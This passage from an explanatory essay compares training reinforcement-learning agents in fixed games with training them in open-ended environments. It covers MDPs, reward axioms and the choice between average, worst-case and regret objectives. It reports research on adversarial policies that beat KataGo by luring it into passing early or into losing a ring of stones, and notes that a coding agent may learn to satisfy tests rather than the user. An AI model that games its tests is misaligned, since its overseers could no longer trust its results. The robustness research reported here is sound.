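# Training agents under uncertainty in open-ended environments rather than fixed games

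## What a fixed game supplies and an open-ended environment does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its best-known successes are in games. The programs that mastered Go, chess and Atari video games practised in fixed games, environments whose designers set the rules, scoring and end before training and never changed them. Much of the work that people now want from these programs, such as driving a car or running errands on a computer, takes place in open-ended environments, where nobody can list all the situations, rules or goals in advance and where they may keep changing. The methods that worked for games carry over only in part, and someone who trains an agent for an open-ended environment has to decide afresh what it should maximise, what it should practise on and how to tell whether the training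 worked.

### The standard model

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (a board position, a camera image, a list of emails) and picks an action. It then receives the next observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy, which textbooks write as π, is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

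What the agent should maximise is the return, the total reward it collects in one run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the return from step *t* onwards as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.86, and the same reward 17 steps away counts for 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. One can also read γ as a guess about how long the run will last: 0.99 amounts to a 1% chance at every step that everything stops. An agent that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead. So whoever sets γ for an assistant whose work unfolds over weeks has already made a decision about its goals, perhaps without noticing.

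Chance makes the return vary from run to run. The standard objective is therefore the average: find the policy π with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[G_0 \mid \pi]$. (A close relative, regret, measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable return.)

The simplest full description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function

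$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In words, the odds of the next state depend on the present state and the chosen action, and on nothing earlier. The agent sees the state in full. If someone knows both functions and the states are few enough to tabulate, no trial and error is necessary, because the best achievable value of each state satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big],$$

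which a computer can solve directly. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Learning comes in when the functions are unknown or the table would be too big.

Go fits this description well. The state is the position on the board, plus enough history to apply the rule against repetition. The actions are the legal moves, and the reward comes at the end, for winning. Both players can see the whole state. The opponent's replies are uncertain, but from one player's side they are part of the transitions.

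Poker does not fit, because a player cannot see the other hands. It needs the partially observable form, the POMDP, in which the environment has a hidden state $w_t$ and the agent gets only an observation, drawn from a distribution $p(o_t \mid w_t)$. A policy that looks only at the latest observation now throws information away. The ideal summary of the past is a belief state $b_t(w)$, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. Bayes' rule keeps it up to date:

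$$b_{t+1}(w') \propto p(o_{t+1} \mid w') \sum_w p(w' \mid w, a_t)\, b_t(w).$$

The agent carries each possibility forward one step, then gives more weight to those that predicted what it just saw. Exact calculation is infeasible for most sizable problems, as Murphy notes, so practical agents instead use a neural network with some memory.

Poker is a fixed game even though players cannot see each other's cards. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has looked at their own two cards knows that the opponent holds one of exactly 1,225 two-card combinations. What a bet reveals depends on how the opponent plays, which the player may not know. But a bet can only change how likely each combination is. It cannot add a combination to the list or change whether a flush beats a straight.

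An office assistant, a language model that manages someone's calendar, might be asked to find an hour for a client next week. It may lack some facts that matter: the booking system emails every guest each time an event moves, the user would rather lose the client than give up a Thursday evening at home, and the firm changes its calendar software on Wednesday. The assistant could ask about some of these, but others have never occurred to the user or the designers.

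### What the designer of a game gets for free

Most obviously, a fixed game supplies known rules. The agent doesn't need to know them, but the designers do, so they can write a simulator. A fixed game also supplies a complete score, because winning is the only goal in a game like Go. Managing a calendar has no such score. Any reward that a designer writes for it, such as one point for each meeting booked, is a proxy for a longer list of goals that nobody has written down.

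A game also ends. Murphy separates episodic tasks, which stop at a terminal state and start afresh, from continual tasks, which may run forever and use average reward instead of the sum. The reset matters more than the change in arithmetic. Losing a game of Go has no lasting consequences because the next game starts with an empty board. If the assistant cancels the wrong meeting, it can apologise and rebook, but four people have already rearranged their mornings.

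A simulator that can be reset at will gives an agent unlimited practice, and current methods use a great deal of it. DeepMind's account of one of its own projects, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), reports 200 billion training steps for each agent in the final generation. At one step per second without stopping, that would take more than 6,000 years.

Finally, a fixed game is stationary. Its rules are the same in the final test as in the first practice game, so old experience stays valid. AlphaZero shows how much depends on this. It started from the basic rules of chess, shogi and Go and beat world-champion programs at all three, but DeepMind points out that it trained separately on each game and had to start the learning process again to take up another.

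### Five kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" covers several different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Kind | For the calendar assistant | Where training deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A colleague accepts some invitations and declines others, for no reason anyone could predict | The choice of objective: average return, worst case or regret |
| Hidden state | The colleague has a private appointment that the calendar does not show | Memory, and practice at working out the present situation |
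| Unknown rules | Moving an event may or may not email all the guests | Practice on many different environments, and exploration |
| Unknown goals | Nobody has told the assistant what a free evening is worth | The design of the reward, doubt about that reward, and checks for a proxy goal (one that matches the intended goal only in training) |
| Change over time | New software arrives on Wednesday | Tests in unfamiliar environments, and learning that goes on after deployment |

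Poker has a lot of the first two sources of uncertainty and none of the rest. Chance also differs from the others because no amount of experience removes it. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and that more experience could reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty.

Designers can turn one of these kinds of uncertainty into another, and much of modern training depends on doing so. Suppose they do not know which rules the agent will meet but can describe a family of possible rules, with a parameter θ that picks out one member. The transition function becomes $p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward $R_\theta(s,a)$. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the positions of walls and monsters as typical free parameters. Setting their values produces a level, which is one fully specified environment, such as a single maze layout. Murphy calls the whole family a contextual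 MDP and notes that it is a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden variable is the description of the environment. The agent can then treat an unknown rule as a hidden fact and reason about it as a poker player reasons about an opponent's cards. The same approach handles unknown goals if θ also sets the reward, and change if θ may drift in ways that someone can describe.

The condition is that somebody writes down the family.

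### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage used the same device, and saw its limit, in *Foundations of Statistics*, the 1954 book that gave Bayesian decision theory its axioms (revised edition, Savage, 1972). In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage accounts for this ignorance of the rules by listing four possible states of the world instead of two, since the egg may be good or rotten and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the rest.

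Taken to its extreme, this would require a person to list every state of the world and choose a plan for their whole life today. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was beyond such planning. In practice, people isolate a small world, a problem narrow enough to plan for in advance. Savage could give no general rule for choosing its limits and left that to judgment and experience. Anyone who builds a simulator makes the same kind of choice.

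Cutting a small world out of a larger one can go wrong in a way that is hard to see from inside the small world. Savage argued that the outcomes in a small world are never really final. For example, a man who chooses a convertible over a sedan is partly betting on a holiday somewhere warm. Suppose that half of the assistant's clients are about to sign a contract, and that a meeting with one of them is worth three times as much as a meeting with anyone else. An assistant that earns one point per meeting and has the right odds will be indifferent between a slot that suits the first group and a slot that suits the second, but the user would choose the first. To reproduce the user's choices with that reward, one would have to give the assistant false odds of 75 to 25. Savage called a simplified world that is internally consistent but has the wrong probabilities a "pseudo-microcosm". He thought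 the danger of mistaking one for the real thing was remote, but he could find no workable test for it and advised caution. His optimism seems misplaced for hand-written rewards.

The economist Ken Binmore argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage's axioms demand only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, and that consistency is worth having only after the person has thought through every piece of news that might arrive. Nobody can do this in a large world, where the list of states itself needs revision along the way. Bayes' rule cannot make that revision, because it only moves probability among states already on the list. Some researchers suspect that agents will always be in this position, a view known as the big world hypothesis. Binmore complains that many economists nevertheless apply Savage's theory everywhere.

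Binmore counts a game as a small world "almost by definition", while Savage excluded chess. Binmore's earlier article, *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), calls a world small if looking before you leap is always feasible, which it plainly is not for a human chess player. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish a list of outcomes that is too long to go through from one that nobody can write. Chess has the first problem, which faster computers and better search have largely dealt with, while the calendar assistant has the second. The second problem is the one that matters for training agents, so a small world here is one whose outcomes someone could list in principle.

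*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws the same distinction with different labels. It uses "risk" when all outcomes and their odds are known, "ambiguity" when the odds are unknown but discoverable, and "uncertainty" only for large worlds. This meaning of "uncertainty" is narrower than the one in ordinary usage or in the table above.

### What "open-ended" means

"Open-ended" has no settled meaning. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022 and found that very few defined it. Some researchers place the openness in the environment, which keeps producing new problems, while others place it in the agent, which sets itself new goals out of something like curiosity. The paper's own minimal definition is that, however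 long an observer has watched, something new to that observer will still appear later.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds a second requirement. Suppose an observer has seen a system's first *t* products and tries to predict later ones. The system is novel if, for any fixed *t*, there is always a later product that is harder to predict than the ones before. It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given product easier to predict. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that jumps between unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also adopts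 this definition, while acknowledging that it makes novelty depend on the observer.

AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, is open-ended by this test because it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that they could learn from, even though the rules of Go never changed. XLand, the 3D world in which DeepMind trained its agents in 2021, is a better example of an open-ended environment because it has billions of possible tasks, but each task still comes with a written goal and its own rewards.

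*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) contrasts the fixed, similar environments usually used in reinforcement learning with what economists call an open world, where events arrive that bear no statistical relation to what came before. It proposes games in which the rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any point. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop halfway through a game of chess. The agent does not know which games are possible, so it cannot treat the change as one more hidden state, as it could if the designers had announced a list of possible changes.

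The calendar assistant's world is open-ended in this last sense, but it may well fail Hughes and colleagues' test. New software, a new manager and a shift in the user's priorities after an illness are all novel, but none of them necessarily makes the next change easier to predict. An agent can therefore train on an endless supply of new tasks and still be unprepared for the kind of change that happens in an ordinary office.

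## Deciding whether a fixed game is good enough

The calendar assistant's designers could still treat its job as a fixed game. They would build a simulated office, award points for good scheduling, train for the highest average return and release the resulting policy. That method has the best track record in the field, so anyone who wants something more elaborate should explain what goes wrong with it. Some critics doubt that a single score can capture what people want. Others accept the score but object to the simulated office and the finished policy.

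### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number the agent receives. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues made the bolder proposal that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Sutton's claim could be true even if Silver's is false, since a reward might describe a goal perfectly without helping an agent learn how to reach it.

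Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They start from histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did, and from lotteries over histories, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. A goal is a ranking of these lotteries. A reward function expresses the goal if it always puts policies in the same order as the ranking does. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms:

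- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one ranks higher or they tie.
- **Transitivity.** If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** If A beats B, then a coin toss between A and C beats the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A beats B and B beats C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(*t*) that depends only on that step.

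All but the last come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and together those four guarantee a number *u* for the worth of each lottery. They do not guarantee a usable reward. One could always define the reward for a step as the change in *u* that it brought, but working that out may require a memory of everything that came before. Temporal indifference removes the need for that memory. With it, the worth of a history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h* is

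$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Some ordinary preferences violate the axioms. Suppose the assistant's user wants as many meetings as possible, provided that they take up no more than one evening a week on average. Plan A gives four meetings and takes up one evening. Plan B gives six and takes up two, so the user prefers A. Plan C gives three meetings and takes up no evenings. Now suppose a coin toss each week chooses between C and one of the other plans. Tossing between A and C gives 3.5 meetings and takes up half an evening on average, while tossing between B and C gives 4.5 meetings and takes up one evening, which is within the limit. The user now prefers the option containing B, which violates the independence axiom. No fixed exchange rate between evenings and meetings reproduces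 both choices, because choosing A over B implies that an evening is worth more than two meetings, while choosing the coin toss with B implies that it is worth less than two. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

Aversion to risk causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the designer penalises variance heavily, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received so that the total is always 1, but a policy without memory cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal indifference and fix it by adding to the state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) attributes the problem with risk-sensitive goals to a violation of independence. A variance penalty violates both conditions, so adding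 memory can produce the right behaviour in this example without making the designer's whole ranking expressible as a reward.

Abel and colleagues also question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, which is different from being equally good. A user who doesn't know whether losing a client is worse than losing a year of Thursday evenings isn't saying they are equally bad, but a reward function still ranks one above the other or treats them as equal.

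A defender can reply that many of these wishes look confused on inspection, and that a user who saw the coin-toss example might well give up the strict limit. Bowling and colleagues also point out that people's inconsistent behaviour is no objection, because someone can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That seems right, but for most jobs the bigger problem is that the theorem only establishes that a reward exists. Bowling and colleagues do give an efficient procedure for building the reward from a ranking, but somebody has to supply the ranking, including for histories that nobody has imagined.

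*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a reward function can exist and still be of little use. For any fixed policy that picks one action in each state, we can define a reward of +1 when the agent does what the policy would do and −1 otherwise. This reward expresses the desired behaviour perfectly, but only someone who already has the policy can write it down. The axioms also don't settle whether an agent can learn to earn a reward once someone has written it. For example, the reward for winning at Go can be stated in one sentence, but for decades no program could earn it against a top professional.

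The axioms also put almost no constraints on the environment. It doesn't have to be resettable, and its rules can change. Someone who thinks the assistant's office is nothing like a game can therefore keep the reward and reject the rest of the recipe.

### Four foundations that hold each other up

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) assume that the agent's goal satisfies all five axioms. They reject four other commitments as unsuited to agents that must keep learning: the Markov decision process as the model of the world, an optimal policy as the product of training, expected summed reward as the measure of success, and benchmarks made of episodes that end and restart.

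It is hard to give up just one of these. Researchers who want training to produce a finished optimal policy need a world where such a policy exists and an agent can find it, so they assume a Markov decision process, usually one where the agent can return to any state it has left. To estimate that policy's expected reward, they need many independent runs from the same starting point, so they build episodic benchmarks. Those benchmarks have an optimal policy, so it is natural to look for one. A researcher who builds a never-ending world but still wants to report average return will end up dividing it into episodes. Minecraft and MuJoCo's simulated robot tasks have no natural end, but researchers often cut them short during training for this reason.

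An agent in one continuing world cannot start over. Bowling and Elelimy note that their readers cannot return to the state they were in before reading that remark. A test of continual learning should also have no fixed optimal policy, because an agent that found one would have nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues similarly complain that the field treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop.

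One defence of a fixed game is to treat whatever is unknown or changing as a hidden state, as designers do when they describe a family of possible rules. Bowling and Elelimy reply that partial observability does not help, because the problem lies in the assumptions that come with the formalism, especially the assumption that the agent can revisit situations.

The successes of the standard recipe are a harder objection to answer. Their own list of celebrated results that rest on all four foundations includes game players such as AlphaGo and Bowling's poker program DeepStack, but also a controller for balloons in the stratosphere. Evidently an environment can be windy and only partly visible and still be close enough to a fixed game for the standard recipe to work.

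As an alternative measure, Bowling and Elelimy propose hindsight rationality, which evaluates whether the agent would have done better, in the situations it actually met, by changing its policy in some systematic way. They concede that this does not rank agents, since two agents meet different situations, and that leaderboards may have to keep using expected discounted return. This limitation matters to anyone who has to choose between two trained assistants. Their critique of the old measure's assumptions is much more convincing than their case for a replacement.

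### Is the world always too big?

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, is that the world is far richer than anything an agent can represent. If so, an agent can't learn everything that matters from a fixed game and then stop, however large its network or varied its training. Even a world with unchanging laws will look to the agent as though it keeps changing, so the best use of its limited capacity is to track, meaning to keep adjusting an approximate solution to whatever part of the world it is in now. For example, a calendar assistant that can remember only ten clients' habits should keep learning its current clients' habits as clients come and go, even if each client's habits never change.

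Earlier attempts to make this precise explicitly capped the agent's memory or computation, which invites the reply that the cap should be raised. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead places the agent inside the environment, as a piece of the same computation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules are enough to run any computer program. An agent in such a world would be a finite patch of cells, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. Everything outside the patch is the agent's environment, and the paper proves that, under a condition on the patch's boundary, this environment is a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. Because the patch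 is finite, it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour, however large it is.

Limited capacity alone doesn't show that the agent should keep learning, so Lewandowski and colleagues add an objective that they call interactivity. Write K(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) for the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. Interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}).$$

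The measure is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to predict from its past. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so the paper approximates the measure with prediction errors, comparing those of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy frozen at the present moment. The paper proves that an agent maximising this approximation is limited by its capacity, and that if the agent stops learning, it does worse than it could.

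In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A standard deep nonlinear network failed to sustain interactivity, and its actions ended up without predictable structure. A deep linear network, a much weaker kind of model, sustained interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, and did better with more layers.

This may not prove much about ordinary tasks. Interactivity measures the benefit of continued learning and is zero by definition when the predictor stops changing, so an agent maximising it must never stop learning. A checkers program is also smaller than the universe that contains it, but it can stop learning without loss once it plays perfectly, because its reward depends only on 32 squares. The big world hypothesis therefore applies to a job only if the parts of the world that affect its reward are themselves too complex for the agent, which is plausible for office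 work but false for checkers.

### A failure inside a fixed game

Go is a fixed game, so the standard training method ought to be reliable for it. Programs learn Go by self-play, in which the agent plays against itself. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone could download. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's network to predict replies, but it learned only from its own moves. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. A hard-coded rule about passing completely stopped this attack. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo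 into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It won 97% of games against KataGo without any defence when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

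KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary stopped winning, so Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

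| Defence | Positions KataGo (or its replacement) examines per move | Games won by a newly trained cyclic adversary | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
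| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, and extra search also helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind much of this work, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. But each defence stopped known attacks and failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the same ring that look nearly identical to a human.

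KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Fights around ring-shaped groups take an enormous number of forms and are so rare in self-play that the network gets too little data to learn them. It also doesn't apply enough of what it learned from other large fights. The same comment describes a separate "gift" attack that exploits the rule against repeating a board position. That rule almost never affects the right move, and the network seems to have learned to ignore it. The designers had supplied every rule correctly, but the agent had still not learned how to apply this one in the few positions where it mattered.

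Such an attack has to be found only once, even if finding it takes a lot of computing. Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,200 days on a single high-end graphics processor, with unlimited access to a copy of its victim, and ordinary opponents don't play the way it does. But a Go expert among Wang and colleagues studied its games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and even won after giving it nine free stones. The attack also depends on the victim's policy staying fixed. A human professional who lost a ring of stones this way would be wary of rings by the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest, without testing it, a defence that updates the program while attackers are still learning.

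In July 2026, the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, also won a match against KataGo by two games to one, as 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, so we can infer little from the match about whether the ring attack still works.

### A checklist

Four questions help decide whether the standard recipe is good enough for a given job. Can someone reset the world after a mistake? Can someone simulate it accurately? Does the score cover everything that matters? Can the agent represent what it needs to know, so that a policy frozen at the end of training will keep working? Here are plausible answers for checkers, a robot that moves stock around a warehouse, and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software).

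| | Checkers | Warehouse robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Yes | Staff can restack boxes but cannot undo an injury | Easy for a copy of the code, impossible for an email already sent |
| Simulation | Exact | Good for shelves and wheels, poor for torn packaging and people | The code itself can run in a sandbox, but its users cannot |
| Score | Complete | Deliveries per hour leave out near misses and wear | Passing tests leaves out security, readability and whether anyone wanted the feature |
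| Representation | Probably, with search | Perhaps, if the layout and stock rarely change | Doubtful, since libraries and users' plans keep changing |

Checkers is probably good enough as a fixed game. But the same reasoning would have approved Go, and KataGo turned out not to represent ring-shaped groups of stones. It therefore makes sense to train an adversary against a checkers program before risking money on it.

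The warehouse's designers can often change the answers by changing the building. If they fence off the aisles, standardise the crates and keep people out while the robot is moving, they remove most of what they could not simulate. The warehouse is then one of Savage's small worlds, and changing the building may well be cheaper than developing a better training objective. If people must share the aisles, the average number of deliveries is a poor guide to whether the robot is safe, and training has to cover situations that the simulator gets wrong.

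For the coding agent, the answer depends on the task. Repairing a function in an isolated copy of a program, with thorough tests, is close to a fixed game. The standard recipe suits it, although the agent may learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user. Maintaining a live payment service for a year fails on all four counts. A company might reasonably use the standard recipe to train an agent on isolated repairs but refuse it access to the live service, even though the code is the same in both.

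## Choosing between average, worst-case and regret objectives

The designers of a warehouse robot that shares its aisles with people can list some of the conditions it will meet, but they cannot fix those conditions in advance. Suppose level A is an ordinary shift, level B is a shift with wet floors, and level C is a shift on which the main conveyor has jammed and hardly anything can reach the loading dock. The designers must choose one policy before they know which level the robot will face. No policy is best in all three, so they need a rule for trading a good result in one level against a bad result in another.

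### Four rules and one example

Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π in level θ, and $p(\theta)$ for the probability of that level. The expected-value rule is the standard objective applied to a family of levels:

$$\max_\pi \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, U_\theta(\pi).$$

Designers who have no probabilities can treat every level as equally likely, an idea that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed doing without probabilities and choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad:

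$$\max_\pi \min_\theta U_\theta(\pi).$$

Savage put forward a different rule in 1951. It starts from regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could have earned there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write it as

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

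where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for level θ. The minimax regret rule makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

Conditional value at risk lies between the average and the worst case. The designers pick a share α, and the measure is the average return over the worst α of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_\theta(\pi) \mid U_\theta(\pi) \le q_\alpha(\pi)\,\big],$$

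where $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the cutoff for that worst share. With α at 100% this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it becomes the worst case.

Suppose the designers have three policies. X drives fast and skids on wet floors, Y drives at a moderate speed, and Z drives slowly along a back route that stays open when the conveyor jams.

| | A (90%) | B (9%) | C (1%) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret | Average of worst 10% |
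|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 10 | 10 | 1 | | | | |
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | **9.00** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7.83 | 0 | **3** | **6.3** |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.99 | **1** | 8 | 1.9 |

The designers would choose X by the average, Z by the worst case and Y by regret. Level C decides the worst-case choice. Compared with Y, Z gives up 6 points on an ordinary shift and 5 on a wet one to gain 1 point on a shift that comes one time in a hundred. If the jam were so bad that no policy could deliver anything, all three would have a worst case of 0, and the designers couldn't use the worst-case rule to choose between them. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each policy's score with the best score possible in that level. No policy can earn more than 1 in level C, so earning nothing there means only 1 point of regret, and level B matters more.

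*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that minimising expected regret is equivalent to minimising expected cost, because the best achievable results subtracted to calculate regret are constants. The subtraction can change the decision only when the aim is to minimise the largest value instead of the average. The paper also compares Wald's rule with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where each cost is a random number between 0 and 1. Wald's rule gives an average cost of 0.343. Minimax regret gives 0.329, only slightly above the 0.325 from minimising the average directly.

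In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result for tasks in which an agent either succeeds or fails. Suppose that some policy succeeds in every solvable level, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes or among failures. Minimax regret then selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable level, because a policy that fails in one has a regret at least as large as the gap, while a policy that succeeds in all of them has a smaller one. Optimising the average or the worst case doesn't guarantee this. An average can favour a policy that fails in a rare level in return for slightly better successes elsewhere, and a single unsolvable level can make the worst case useless for choosing between policies.

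Minimax regret has a weakness too. As Beukman and colleagues note, it gives no way to choose between policies with the same largest regret. A policy that earns 7, 7 and 0 ties with Y on this measure, although it does worse than Y on ordinary shifts and no better on the others.

With conditional value at risk, the designers would choose Y for any α between about 1.2% and 41%, so they would not have to set α precisely. They would still need the probabilities, which Wald's and Savage's rules do not require.

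### Training on random levels

Domain randomization applies the expected-value rule to training. Before each practice run, the simulator draws a level at random from a distribution the designers fixed. Levels can differ, for example, in the robot's mass, the friction of the floor or the delay before a motor responds. The agent then trains as usual to maximize its average return.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, credits randomising the simulator with some well-known results. In one, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom learned to turn objects over in its fingers. OpenAI then widened the random ranges as the policy improved, and the hand learned to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. But randomisation does not make up for a bad simulator. The survey also describes work on four-legged robots in which randomising the dynamics was not enough, so the researchers first had to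 improve their model of the motors and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

The choice of distribution strongly affects which option has the highest average. If the warehouse designers sampled their three levels equally often, X would average 3.3, Y 5.0 and Z 1.7, so they would choose Y. If they then split the ordinary shift into four nearly identical levels, such as one for each of four weekdays, and sampled all six levels equally often, X would again have the highest average.

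Wider randomization ranges do not always improve performance. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without randomization with policies trained on four increasingly wide ranges. A narrow range often improved performance in the test environments, but widening it further could reduce the gains. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a likely reason: a policy that must work on very different robots may favour actions that are safe for all of them, and so move cautiously even on the intended robot. Training for average performance can therefore make an agent overly cautious, a criticism usually made of worst-case training.

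Randomization also helps language models that use software tools in some ways. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly perturbed tasks with a copy trained on clean tasks. Although the perturbations did not include runtime errors, the drop in performance caused by such errors was 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%, smaller for the first model. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to keep retrying. Randomization did not help it distinguish tools that share a name.

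Some theory favours averaging. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies a simplified problem in which a controller steers a system with linear dynamics after estimating those dynamics from N samples. With a well-chosen distribution, domain randomization attains the best possible rate of improvement as N grows. The paper also improves the proven rate for worst-case control from 1/√N to 1/N. Worst-case control still falls short of domain randomization, and the paper conjectures that its caution makes this unavoidable. However, worst-case control can keep the system stable with only a coarse estimate, so it may need less data to get started than a method that treats the estimate as exact. If this carries over to harder problems, a robot in a new warehouse should plan for the worst case at first and for the average once it has more data.

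### Planning against the worst rules

A robust Markov decision process applies Wald's rule to doubt about the transition function. Instead of a single function P, the designers specify a set $\mathcal{P}$ of functions that might be true, typically everything within some distance of their best estimate. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of introductory notes, gives the equation for the value of each state:

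$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

This is the usual equation for V with a minimum added. A computer can solve it by repetition:

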